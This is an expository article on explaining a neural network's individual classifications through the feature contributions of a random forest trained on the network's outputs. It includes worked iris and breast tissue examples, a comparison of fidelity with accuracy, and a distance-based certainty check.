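# Explaining a neural network's individual predictions through the feature contributions of a random forest that mimics it

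## Background: the network, the forest and the mimic

An artificial neural network used for classification assigns each case a class without giving reasons. A chemist whose network labels a molecule as toxic, or a doctor whose network places a patient in a high-risk group, will often want to know why. Explaining this means accounting for the class given to a single case, or instance, rather than for the network's behaviour in general.

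One way to explain a network's individual predictions is to train a second, more readable model on the network's answers and then explain that model. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, did this with a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. They split the forest's prediction for each instance into one number per feature, or input variable, such as the length of a petal. The number is positive if the feature moved the prediction towards a class and negative if it moved the prediction away.

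The motivating example is a pair of toxic chemicals with similar structures, where the features are chemical substructures. Suppose a chemist extracts if-then rules from the network and finds that both molecules satisfy the same rule. The rule then explains both classifications in the same way, although most of the toxicity may come from one substructure in the first molecule and from another in the second. A chemist who wants to design a safer compound needs to know which substructure to change, and a number showing how much each one contributes would help.

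The work exists in two versions. The paper above, from the International Conference on Computational Science, has two authors. Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021) is a longer accepted manuscript with the same title, and contains a worked example with iris flowers and a comparison with extracted rules. The longer version states that no method yet existed for interpreting a network's individual predictions, which was out of date by 2021. The conference version cites two such methods: LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. It claims only that no such method analyses the network's structure. Even this is doubtful, since it also cites work on integrated gradients, which uses a network's gradients to attribute a single prediction to its inputs.

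### Classifiers and networks

A classifier is a function that uses the features of an instance to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the usual way to build one. A learning algorithm receives training examples, each a list of feature values with the correct class, and builds a function that should also work on instances outside the training set. One widely used dataset describes 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three types (setosa, versicolor and virginica), with four measurements per flower: the length and width of the sepal and of the petal.

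The networks in the 2021 work have one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between the inputs and the outputs. Each input unit holds the value of one feature. A hidden unit multiplies these values by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into a fixed range, commonly with the logistic function:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and output = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

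The output units, one for each class, do the same with the values of the hidden units, and the network predicts the class with the highest output. Training by backpropagation adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples.

Anyone with access to the network can print out its weights, but they are hard to interpret, partly because there are so many. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar set the number of hidden units to half the combined number of inputs and outputs, so their network for a set of enzyme inhibitors with 255 features and two classes has about 128 hidden units and about 33,000 weights. As Craven points out, the hidden units also combine features, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, and it can even reverse. A property that an expert would recognise may be spread over many hidden units.

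### Trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an instance by a sequence of simple tests. Palczewska and colleagues print the rules of a three-tree forest for the iris data. One of the trees classifies a flower as virginica if its petal is wider than 1.75 cm, and as setosa if its petal is 0.8 cm wide or narrower. For flowers in between, the tree tests the length of the sepal. If the sepal is 6.65 cm or shorter, the flower is classified as versicolor. If it is longer, the tree tests the length of the petal and classifies the flower as versicolor up to 4.95 cm and as virginica above that. Each flower follows a path from the first test, at the root of the tree, to an end point, or leaf, which carries the class.

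An algorithm grows a tree by starting with all the training instances at the root, trying many possible tests, and splitting the instances with the test that best separates the classes. It then repeats this with the instances on each side of the split. Each node therefore holds a subset of the training instances, and each class makes up some share of that subset. An instance's feature contributions are calculated from the changes in these shares along its path through the tree.

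A single tree depends heavily on its training data, and a random forest reduces this dependence by combining many trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a forest as a collection of trees that differ by some random element in their construction and each cast one vote for a class. Usually, each tree is trained on a random subset of the training instances, and each split is chosen using only a random selection of the features.

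An invented flower shows how the three-tree iris forest votes. Its sepal is 7 cm long, and its petal is 5.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide. The tree described above classifies it as virginica because its sepal is longer than 6.65 cm and its petal is longer than 4.95 cm. The other two trees classify it as versicolor because its petal is narrower than 1.55 cm. The forest therefore classifies it as versicolor, by two votes to one.

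### The network as an oracle

The idea of fitting a readable model to a network's outputs comes from rule extraction, which is research on turning trained networks into if-then rules. Decompositional methods derive a rule for each unit from its weights and then join the rules together. Pedagogical methods ignore the weights and treat the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input. They then look for rules that fit the pairs of inputs and classes.

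Early pedagogical methods searched through candidate rules and tested each against the network, but this search soon becomes unmanageable. Craven notes that n yes-or-no features give 3ⁿ possible rules, because each feature can appear in a rule as "yes", as "no" or not at all. With 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik replaced the search with an ordinary learning problem in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network to label the training examples and grows a decision tree on those labels.

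TREPAN also exploits the fact that an oracle can label as many instances as one likes. Near the bottom of an ordinary tree few training examples remain, and the tests there are often poor. TREPAN generates further instances that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, obtains the network's class for each, and considers at least 1,000 instances before it settles on a split. It also works first on the part of the tree where the copy is worst, by giving each node the score

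reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of instances that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A node that 40% of instances reach, with agreement on 70% of them, scores 0.12 and takes precedence over a node with a reach of 10% and agreement on half, which scores 0.05.

The network correctly classified 84.5% of the test cases in a set of heart-disease records, compared with 81.8% for the TREPAN tree and 71.0% for a conventional tree grown directly from the data. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of the cases. Across the four datasets that Craven and Shavlik tried, agreement ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. They limited the trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable.

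Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar kept the network as an oracle but generated no new instances for it to label. It labels only the existing data, which for the irises is 120 flowers. The forest is therefore not trained on the network's classifications of flowers unlike those 120, and may mimic the network poorly on them.

### Why a forest, and what it costs

One argument for using a forest is that it can follow the network more closely than a single tree. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes, while the boundary between two classes in a network is usually curved. In *AI-Driven Validation of Digital Agriculture Models*, Romero-Gainza and Stewart (2023) trained a forest of 20 trees on the outputs of a network that detects leaf damage in photographs of soybean fields. They compare the problem to approximating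 the area under a curve with rectangles. More trees make more cuts, which gives a finer approximation. Palczewska and colleagues also expect a forest to be more accurate than one tree. They add that a forest does not overfit, meaning that it does not fit the peculiarities of its training data at the expense of new cases, but their own results count against this claim. On a set of German credit records, their forest agreed with the network on 96.5% of the training instances and 81.4% of new ones.

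The example of the toxic molecules suggests a further reason, which the authors do not state. Two molecules that end in the same leaf of a single tree have had the same results on the same tests, so they share a rule. They also share all their contributions, since these depend only on the path through the tree, so contributions from one tree would not help the chemist distinguish them. In a forest, the two molecules' contributions will usually differ if their paths differ in even one tree. The ability to distinguish similar cases therefore comes as much from having many trees as from using numbers in place of rules.

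With thousands of features, as in genetic or chemical data, rules also become too long and too numerous to read. A random forest has the same problem. The three-tree iris forest yields 16 rules for only four features, and they can contradict one another, as the invented flower showed. Pruning reduces them to six, but the rules of a forest with hundreds of deep trees would be impractical to read. Feature contributions restore some readability by reducing the forest's treatment of an instance to a short list of numbers, but they omit the thresholds. A botanist would learn that petal width counted heavily towards versicolor, but not that the dividing line was 1.55 cm.

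The contributions explain the network indirectly, since they describe the forest, which approximates the network. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish transparent models, which people can inspect directly, from explanations added after training, which commonly take the form of substitute models. They warn that such explanations can mislead or be unstable.

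### Fidelity and accuracy

How well the forest copies the network is a separate question from how well the network classifies, so each needs its own measure. Accuracy is the share of instances on which a model gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which the mimic forest, which is trained on the network's answers, gives the same class as the network. An invented example with six loan applicants shows how much the two can differ.

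| Applicant | True class | Network | Mimic forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good risk | good risk | good risk |
| 2 | good risk | bad risk | bad risk |
| 3 | bad risk | bad risk | bad risk |
| 4 | bad risk | good risk | good risk |
| 5 | good risk | good risk | good risk |
| 6 | bad risk | good risk | bad risk |

The network classifies three of the six applicants correctly, an accuracy of 50%. The forest agrees with the network on five of the six, a fidelity of 83%, and repeats its mistakes on applicants 2 and 4. For applicant 6, the network predicts "good risk" and the forest correctly predicts "bad risk". This disagreement raises the forest's accuracy to 67%, but it is a failure for anyone who wants to explain the network, because the forest's reasons for "bad risk" cannot be the network's reasons for "good risk".

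Something similar happened with a real dataset in the 2021 work, which contains 151 evaluations of teaching assistants, scored low, medium or high. In the longer manuscript, the network has an average accuracy of 0.533 on new instances, and the forest agrees with the network on 0.934 of them. (The conference paper gives 0.64 for the accuracy and 0.53 for the area under the curve, and seems to have swapped the two values.) By either accuracy figure, the forest is a faithful copy of a network that is wrong more than a third of the time. The forest's feature contributions might still help show what the network does, but they would be a poor guide to what makes a good teaching assistant.

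Fidelity measures only whether two models predict the same classes, so they can agree on every instance in a test set while relying on different features. Romero-Gainza and Stewart acknowledge that features are not guaranteed to have the same importance in their forest as in their network, and that the network's opacity makes conclusions drawn from the forest hard to verify.

### The method in five steps

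With the irises as the example, the procedure of Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar runs as follows.

1. Train the network on 90 flowers with their true classes. Another 30 serve to test it, and the last 30 stay aside as new instances.
2. Put the 120 flowers used for training and testing through the network and record the class that it gives to each. These answers replace the true classes, including where the network is wrong.
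3. Train the random forest on the 120 flowers with the network's answers as labels. The forest receives only the chosen class, without the network's scores for the other classes.
4. Calculate the feature contributions for a new flower, by adding up for each feature the changes in the class's share along the flower's path and averaging over the trees.
5. Run the certainty check. It compares the flower's contributions with a typical set of contributions for each class, and the authors trust the explanation if the nearest class is the one that the network gave.

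The first three steps take place once for each network. An expert who asks about another flower needs only the last two steps and the typical contributions, which the authors calculate once from the forest's training data.

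## Contributions in a forest: ten iris flowers and a set of breast tissue samples

The fourth step of the method, calculating feature contributions, needs only a trained random forest and an instance. It works the same way whether the forest learnt from a network's predictions or from the true classes. Researchers developed it to explain ordinary forests, years before the 2021 work applied it to a forest that mimics a network.

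Kuz'min, Polishchuk and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretation of QSAR Models Based on Random Forest Methods*, introduced the calculation for forests that predict a number, such as the strength of a chemical's effect. Their method does not apply directly to forests that predict classes, since "benign" and "malignant" have no average. Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting random forest models using a feature contribution method*, solved this by using the share of training instances that belong to a class, which is a number. Ando Saabas published the same calculation in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?*, and wrote in the comments that he had developed it independently and only later learnt of a paper from about the same time. His software package, *treeinterpreter*, performs it for forests built with the Python library scikit-learn. The contributions therefore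 have several names, and *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (2021) treats "Saabas value" and "conditional feature contribution" as synonyms.

### The calculation

Suppose a forest has two classes, versicolor and virginica, and we follow virginica's share of the training instances in each node. When a new flower passes from a parent node to a child node, this share usually changes. The change is the local increment, and it belongs to the feature that the parent node tests:

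local increment = share in the child node − share in the parent node

All other features have an increment of zero at that step. A feature's contribution in one tree is the sum of its local increments along the flower's path from the root to a leaf. Its contribution in a forest of T trees is the average of these sums:

contribution of a feature = (1/T) × (sum of its local increments in all T trees)

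Along any path, the intermediate shares cancel when the increments are added up, which leaves the share in the leaf minus the share in the root. Averaging over the trees gives

average share in the leaves = baseline + sum of all contributions

where the baseline is the average share in the roots. The contributions therefore account for the whole distance between the baseline and the forest's result for this flower, with nothing left over.

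### Ten flowers and two trees

Palczewska and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on ten irises, five versicolor and five virginica, with a forest of two trees. They trained each tree on seven of the ten flowers. The trees use only two of the four features, petal length and sepal width.

The first tree makes a single test, on petal length, and classifies flowers with longer petals as virginica. The second tree also begins with petal length and classifies flowers with long petals as virginica. It tests the sepal width of the rest and classifies those with narrow sepals as versicolor. If the sepals are wide, it tests petal length again, with a lower threshold.

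Flower x1 is a versicolor with a petal 4.5 cm long and a sepal 3.2 cm wide. Its path through the two trees has four steps.

| Tree | Feature tested | Virginica share before | Virginica share after | Local increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | petal length | 3/7 | 0 | −3/7 |
| 2 | petal length | 4/7 | 1/4 | −9/28 |
| 2 | sepal width | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | petal length | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

The contributions follow from the last column:

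petal length: ½ × (−3/7 − 9/28 − 1/2) = −0.625

sepal width: ½ × (0 + 1/4) = +0.125

The baseline is ½ × (3/7 + 4/7) = 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.625 = 0. Petal length is the reason neither tree votes for virginica.

The positive contribution of sepal width, +0.125, may look odd for a versicolor. It comes from the four training flowers with shorter petals in the second tree. One of the four was a virginica with a wide sepal, and only two of them had wide sepals, so the share of virginica rose from a quarter among the four to a half among those two. Since the contribution rests on only four flowers, readers should not take it as a fact about irises in general.

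The same calculation for all ten flowers gives only five different results:

| Flowers | True class | Sepal width | Petal length | Share of votes for virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x3 | versicolor | +0.125 | −0.625 | 0 |
| x2, x4, x5 | versicolor | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| x6, x7, x9 | virginica | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| x8 | virginica | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| x10 | virginica | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

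For x8 and x10, the two trees disagree and the forest chooses a class at random. Palczewska and colleagues interpret both ties as evidence for one class balanced by evidence for the other. This is right, but the contributions show it only for x8. For x10, they are all zero, just as they would be if no feature had affected the trees' predictions. Yet both trees tested the flower's petal length. At 5.2 cm, the petal is too short for virginica in the first tree (an increment of −3/7) and long enough in the second (+3/7), so the average is zero.

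The tie for x8 has a different cause. The first tree did not train on x8 and wrongly classifies it as versicolor. The second tree did train on x8, which was the only virginica among its flowers with shorter petals, so one of its leaves is virginica only because of x8. Welling, Refsgaard and colleagues (2016) describe the general problem in *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests*. A training instance helps to determine the class share of the leaf it ends up in. To avoid this, they calculate the contributions of a training instance only from trees that did not train on it. When each tree draws its training instances at random with replacement, this leaves about 37% of the trees. For x8 it would leave only the first tree, and the contribution of petal length would change from −0.125 to −3/7. A new instance does not have this problem, because no tree has trained on it.

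### When the contributions add up to the votes

In the iris example, the baseline plus the contributions equals the share of trees that vote for virginica. This depends on every leaf containing training instances of only one class, a condition that Palczewska and colleagues call unanimity. The virginica share in a leaf is then 0 or 1, the same as the tree's vote.

Suppose instead that a leaf holds three virginicas and two versicolors. The share of virginica is 0.6, but the tree casts its entire vote for virginica. If a flower ended in such a leaf in every tree, every tree would vote for virginica, but the baseline and the contributions would add up to only 0.6, so they would still describe the flower's path but not reproduce the forest's vote.

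Whether this matters depends on the software. Welling and colleagues explain that the original random forest reduces each leaf to a single vote, while scikit-learn averages the shares in the leaves. The sum is therefore exact in scikit-learn whatever the leaves contain. With majority votes, it is exact if the trees grow until every leaf is pure, as is usual for classification, but not if the user stops them early.

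The baseline can differ slightly from the class's share in the full training set, because each tree trains on a random sample. Half of the ten irises are virginica, but the shares at the roots of the two trees are 3/7 and 4/7. The differences from one half, −1/14 and +1/14, happen to cancel. Welling and colleagues record the difference between the baseline and the full training set's share as the contribution of an additional "feature 0", which approaches zero as the number of trees grows.

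With more than two classes, each increment is a list of numbers, one per class. For example, a node might hold ten flowers of each of the three iris types, and a test on petal length might separate the ten setosas from the rest. For a flower that goes with the other twenty, the share of setosa falls from a third to zero, and the shares of versicolor and virginica each rise from a third to a half. The increment is therefore (−1/3, +1/6, +1/6). The numbers in an increment always add up to zero because the shares in any node add up to one.

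Palczewska and colleagues use only the feature contributions to the class that the forest predicts. This keeps the explanation short, but it can hide which classes a feature distinguishes. In the example, petal length contributes +1/6 to virginica only because it excludes setosa, and it doesn't separate virginica from versicolor. Explaining why the forest predicts virginica rather than versicolor requires the contributions to both classes.

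### How to read a contribution

A positive contribution means that the tests on a feature, on balance, moved the instance into groups where the class was more common. It does not mean that higher values of the feature generally favour the class. When a reader of Saabas's post asked whether a negative contribution implied such a rule, Saabas replied that the contribution applies only to that instance and that the same feature could contribute positively for another. This is the main difference from a linear model, where a feature has the same coefficient for every instance.

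A feature's contribution also depends on the other features. Another reader compared two houses that differed only in living area and expected only that feature's contribution to differ. But the number of rooms, which was the same for both houses, contributed −96 to one predicted price and −44 to the other. A reply in the comments said that a change in one feature can send an instance down a different branch of the tree, where the tests may involve completely different features.

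The size of a contribution also doesn't show how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. Flowers x1 and x8 both have a contribution of +0.125 from sepal width. If x1 had a narrow sepal, the second tree would still classify it as versicolor, and the share of votes for virginica would stay at zero. If x8 had a narrow sepal, the second tree would switch from virginica to versicolor, and the share would fall from 0.5 to zero. So a chemist who wants to know whether removing a substructure would make a molecule safer has to run the changed molecule through the model.

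The size of an increment also depends on how the test divides the training instances. In the second tree, the first test sends four training flowers to one side, with an increment of −9/28, and three to the other, with an increment of +12/28. The two increments cancel when each is multiplied by its number of flowers, and Welling and colleagues note that this must happen at every split. A test that separates a few unusual instances from many ordinary ones therefore gives the few a large increment and the many a small one in the opposite direction. Welling and colleagues observed this in a forest that predicts couples' choice of contraception. Features such as the wife's religion, for which most people had the same value, shifted the prediction a lot for the minority and only slightly for everyone else.

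A contribution of zero has several possible causes. The simplest is that no tree tested the feature on the instance's path. In the ten-flower forest, petal width has a contribution of zero for every flower because neither tree uses it. The zero doesn't mean that petal width is uninformative. It would have separated the two types perfectly, since the versicolor petals are at most 1.5 cm wide and the virginica petals at least 1.8 cm. Increments can also cancel, as they do for flower x10. Finally, a feature can have an increment of zero because it matters only in combination with another. *Random forest interpretation* (Saabas, 2016) gives the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition is informative by itself, so a tree's first test leaves the share unchanged and the tested feature has an increment of zero, although the outcome depends on it.

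Every contribution is relative to the baseline, which comes from the training data. In the breast tissue data that Palczewska and colleagues used, 139 of the 380 training samples were malignant, so the baseline for "malignant" is about 0.37. A sample's contributions add up to about +0.63 if every tree votes "malignant" and about −0.37 if every tree votes "benign". The forest is equally certain in both cases, so the larger numbers for malignant samples are partly due to how few of the training samples were malignant. With equal numbers of malignant and benign samples in training, the totals would be +0.5 and −0.5.

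The baseline also differs from the decision threshold. A sample with 45% of the votes for "malignant" has contributions that add up to about +0.08, because 45% is above the average of the training data, but the forest still classifies it as benign. A doctor who saw mostly positive numbers might expect a malignant classification.

### The breast tissue forest

The breast tissue data describe 569 samples taken with a fine needle, of which 357 were benign and 212 malignant. Image analysis measured ten characteristics of the cell nuclei, such as radius, texture, area and concavity (the extent of dents in the outline). Each characteristic has three features: the mean, the standard error and the average of the three largest values. Palczewska and colleagues removed features that largely duplicated others, leaving 17. They then trained a forest of 500 trees on two thirds of the samples. The forest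 misclassified six of the remaining 189, an accuracy of 0.968.

With 17 numbers for each sample, it is hard to tell whether an individual explanation is unusual. The authors therefore calculated a typical set of contributions for each class, using the median contribution of each feature. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2014), defines these medians over the training instances that the forest classifies correctly and calls them the "standard level" of the class. The median is suitable because a few extreme samples hardly affect it.

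Five features had large medians: the mean area of the nuclei, their mean concavity, the variation in their area, and the largest values for perimeter and for the number of concave parts of the outline. Two existing measures of importance, which describe the forest as a whole, also ranked these features highly. One measures how much accuracy the forest loses when a feature's values are shuffled, and the other measures how well the tests on a feature separate the classes. The agreement is reassuring but adds little by itself, since all three results come from the same forest. Kuz'min and colleagues had already written that contributions do not replace such measures. The advantage of contributions is that they can be calculated for each sample.

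About 80% of the test samples that the forest classified as malignant had contributions close to the medians for that class. One of these was sample 3, which every tree classified as malignant.

A single set of medians would be misleading if a class contained several distinct groups. If some molecules were toxic because of one mechanism and some because of another, the medians might resemble neither group. The 2014 version therefore also divides the contributions of each class into clusters, using the k-means algorithm, which groups instances so that they lie close to the centre of their group. A core cluster is relatively large, has a small average distance from its centre, and consists of instances on which almost all trees agree. The definition has no fixed thresholds, and the paper recommends trying fewer clusters than the standard statistical criteria indicate, because those criteria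 lead to extra clusters for outliers.

In the breast tissue data, they settled on three clusters per class.

| Class | Samples in cluster | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| benign | 213 | 0.068 |
| benign | 16 | 0.262 |
| benign | 12 | 0.220 |
| malignant | 109 | 0.111 |
| malignant | 20 | 0.241 |
| malignant | 10 | 0.336 |

Each class has one core cluster, containing 88% of the benign training samples and 78% of the malignant ones. The medians worked well here because they lie near the centre of each class's only core cluster. In the small clusters, the trees agreed less and the contributions varied more, which suggests that the forest reached the same class in less usual ways. The authors also report that clustering the samples by their measurements instead of their contributions produced no useful groups in several examples.

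Plain distance from the centre treats all features alike, although some contributions vary widely within a cluster and others hardly at all. The 2014 version therefore proposes a log-likelihood, which weights each feature by its variability:

log-likelihood = constant − Σ (contribution − cluster mean)² / (2 × variance)

A contribution 0.03 away from the cluster's mean lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 if the standard deviation of that feature's contributions is 0.01, but by only 0.18 if the standard deviation is 0.05. In the test data, the log-likelihoods for the two core clusters separated benign from malignant samples well. However, log-likelihoods for different clusters are not directly comparable, so one cannot assign a sample to the class with the higher value.

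The formula assumes that the contributions of different features vary independently. The authors concede that this is not strictly true, but argue that there are too few samples to estimate the dependence. With 17 features, they would have to estimate 153 variances and covariances, and the malignant core cluster has 109 samples. The assumption is weakest where the trees are nearly unanimous, because the contributions must then add up to almost the same total for every sample, so if one is lower than usual, others have to be higher.

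For a new instance, the authors advise considering both the trees' votes and the feature contributions. If most trees agree and the contributions are close to the centre of a core cluster, the user can trust the prediction. Otherwise, the user should allow for a higher risk of error. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar later adapted the medians and clusters to check explanations from a mimic forest.

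### Samples 194 and 537

Two malignant samples show how feature contributions can add to the information in the votes. The forest classified both correctly, with 70.2% of the trees voting "malignant" for sample 194 and 76.6% for sample 537. The votes don't explain why the remaining trees disagreed.

The largest perimeter, the mean area and the variation in area usually make some of the largest positive contributions in malignant samples, but in both of these samples their contributions were clearly negative. The vote shares were still well above the baseline of about 0.37, so other features must have more than offset them. According to the 2014 version, the mean texture, the largest values for texture and the largest values for concavity, which normally play a small part, were instrumental in the correct classification. A ranking of features for the whole forest could not have revealed this,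 because it averages over samples in which texture hardly matters.

The two versions of the study differ on one of these features. Both report the same votes for the two samples and name the two texture features, but the third feature is the variation in concavity in the 2013 paper and the largest values for concavity in the 2014 version. The numbers also differ in scale, with the axis in the plot of these samples going down to −0.3 in the earlier version and only to −0.10 in the later one. The role of texture and the negative contribution of perimeter are the safer findings because they appear in both versions.

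### Two flowers with similar votes

The predictions for two iris flowers show more directly why it is useful to look beyond the votes. Palczewska and colleagues trained another forest on 100 flowers of all three types, and it correctly classified 47 of the other 50. It classified flower 120 as versicolor with 88% of the votes and flower 150 as virginica with 86%. Judging by the votes, the two predictions deserve about the same confidence, but both flowers are virginicas, so the first prediction is wrong.

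| Flower | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Votes for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.059 | +0.014 | +0.053 | +0.448 | 88% |
| 150 | −0.097 | +0.035 | +0.259 | +0.339 | 86% |

The contributions are towards the class the forest predicted in each case. They total 0.574 for flower 120 and 0.536 for flower 150. Subtracting these totals from the votes leaves baselines of 0.31 and 0.32, close to the one third expected with three equally common types.

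In this forest, the two petal features usually contribute between 0.25 and 0.35 each. Flower 150 fits that pattern, and only its sepal length counts against virginica. For flower 120, nearly all the support for versicolor comes from petal width, while petal length, which normally contributes just as much, adds almost nothing. The authors take this imbalance as a warning that the prediction might be wrong.

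The example shows that feature contributions can reveal a difference that isn't visible in the votes. It does not show how often an unusual pattern accompanies an error, because the authors chose two flowers whose true classes they knew. Samples 194 and 537 also had unusual contributions, but the forest classified both correctly. To judge how useful unusual patterns are as a warning, one would need to count how many correctly classified instances also have them. Without that count, an unusual pattern is a reason to look at a case again, but only weak evidence that the model has made a mistake.

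### The test over 100 forests

Training a random forest involves chance, and if the contributions changed substantially each time the forest was retrained, they would explain little beyond one particular run of the algorithm. Palczewska and colleagues tested whether they did, using the breast tissue data. They set sample 3 aside and trained 100 forests of 500 trees, each on a new random selection of 379 of the other 568 samples. The average accuracy was 0.963.

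For each forest, the authors calculated the median contributions of each class, separately for training and test samples. The medians varied only moderately between forests, and the authors conclude that any of the 100 would have led to the same findings about the important features. The medians varied slightly more for the test samples, as expected for instances the trees had not seen. The contributions of sample 3, which none of the forests had trained on, were similarly stable, and the authors report similar results for other samples.

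This is good evidence that the typical contributions of a class do not depend on which samples were drawn for training. But the forests shared much of their training data, since two random selections of 379 out of 568 samples have about 253 in common on average, or two thirds of each. All 100 forests also used the same features, measured in the same way at the same source. The test therefore shows that the contributions are stable across forests trained on different samples of the same data, but a forest trained on another hospital's samples could still yield different contributions.

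The evidence is weaker for individual explanations. A class median evens out much of the variation in single samples, and sample 3 was an easy case, on which every tree in the original forest agreed. An expert is more likely to want an explanation for a sample like 194, where the trees are divided, but the paper gives no such figures for it. In such hard cases, even the order of the most important features may depend on the particular forest.

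*Local MDI+* (2025), which proposes a different way to calculate feature importance for single instances, later measured this more directly. It refitted random forests to the same data and counted how many different features appeared among an instance's most important ones across the fits. A lower count means that the method selects features more consistently. The proposed method had lower counts than the methods it was compared with on all the datasets, for both classification and regression. So even on the same data, how much an instance's top features change from one forest to the next depends partly on the method that ranks them.

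## Three iris flowers: a network's predictions explained through a forest

The certainty check should show whether an expert can trust the forest's feature contributions as an explanation of the network. In the longer manuscript, Palczewska and colleagues apply the whole procedure to three iris flowers, from the network's predicted class to the result of the check. The flowers come from the 30 they had set aside, so neither the network nor the forest was trained on them. The measurements are in centimetres.

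| | Flower 1 | Flower 2 | Flower 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.6 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Sepal width | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Petal length | 1.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Petal width | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| True class | setosa | virginica | virginica |
| Network's class | setosa | virginica | versicolor |

Flower 3 is hard to classify because its petal is as long as a typical virginica's but narrow like a versicolor's. Of the 50 virginicas in the dataset, 41 have petals at least 5.1 cm long, while only one versicolor does. Only three virginicas have petals 1.5 cm wide or less, compared with 45 versicolors. The network wrongly classified the flower as versicolor.

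The mimic forest gives these contributions:

| Flower | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.2193 | +0.4386 | 0.6579 |
| 2 | +0.0432 | 0 | +0.3243 | +0.2816 | 0.6491 |
| 3 | −0.0256 | +0.1100 | −0.1278 | +0.4031 | 0.3597 |

For flowers 1 and 2, both petal features support the predicted class. For flower 3, petal width provides most of the support and petal length counts against the prediction. In an earlier study, Palczewska and colleagues found similar contributions for flower 120, another virginica with a long, narrow petal that their forest classified as versicolor. That forest learnt from the true classes, not from a network's predictions, so the pattern may come from the overlap between virginica and versicolor rather than from anything particular to this network.

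The manuscript does not give the forest's class for flower 3, but we can infer it from the totals. If all the trees agree on a flower, the baseline and the contributions add up to 1. The totals for flowers 1 and 2 then imply baselines of 0.342 for setosa and 0.351 for virginica, which leaves 0.307 for versicolor. Adding 0.307 to flower 3's total gives 0.667, or two votes out of three. The other two baselines would give 0.702 and 0.711, which three trees with pure leaves cannot produce. (According to the manuscript, there were as many trees as features, which would be four for the irises, but the printed iris rules also come from three trees.) So the forest almost certainly agreed with the network that flower 3 was a versicolor, by two votes to one.

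### The certainty check step by step

The typical set of contributions for a class is its class representative, and the full check has five steps.

1. Calculate the contributions of the 120 flowers in the forest's training data.
2. Keep only the flowers for which the network's class, the forest's class and the true class are the same.
3. Summarise the contributions of the remaining flowers in each class, using either the medians or the centre of a cluster.
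4. Calculate the distance from the new flower's contributions to each class representative.
5. Find the nearest class. If it is the network's class, trust the contributions as an explanation of the network. Otherwise, do not trust them.

The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one:

distance = √ Σ (flower's contribution − representative's contribution)²

The method uses medians if the contributions within a class vary little. If they vary more, it groups them into clusters and takes the centre of the core cluster. The 2021 version drops the 2014 study's conditions on a core cluster's size and votes. It chooses the cluster with the smallest variance and allows several representatives if clusters tie, for example at a variance of zero. Taken literally, this rule would let a single odd flower represent its class, because a cluster of one always has a variance of zero. This is probably unintended,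 since the 2021 version's own example emphasises the two largest groups.

The second step could also make the check reject explanations that would help an expert understand the network's errors. The representatives come only from correct predictions, so they show how the forest typically reaches the right class. If the network makes a mistake and the forest repeats it for the same reasons, the contributions would explain the mistake well. But they might look unlike those of any correctly classified flower, and the check would then reject them.

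### Why the check rejects flower 3

In the example, the class representatives are medians:

| Feature | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0 | 0 | 0.0432 |
| Sepal width | 0 | 0.0267 | 0 |
| Petal length | 0.2193 | 0.4132 | 0.3243 |
| Petal width | 0.4386 | 0.2531 | 0.2816 |

To calculate flower 3's distance to setosa, we subtract the setosa column from the flower's contributions, which gives −0.0256, 0.1100, −0.3471 and −0.0355. The squares of these differences add up to 0.1345, and the distance is the square root, 0.3667. The next table shows the squared differences for all three classes.

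| Class | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width | Sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | 0.0007 | 0.0121 | 0.1205 | 0.0013 | 0.1345 | 0.3667 |
| versicolor | 0.0007 | 0.0069 | 0.2927 | 0.0225 | 0.3228 | 0.5681 |
| virginica | 0.0047 | 0.0121 | 0.2044 | 0.0148 | 0.2360 | 0.4858 |

The distances match those in the manuscript. The explanation fails the check because the nearest class is setosa, whereas the network predicted versicolor, which is the furthest of the three. Petal length accounts for about nine tenths of each sum, because it counts against the prediction for flower 3 but supports the prediction in all three representatives.

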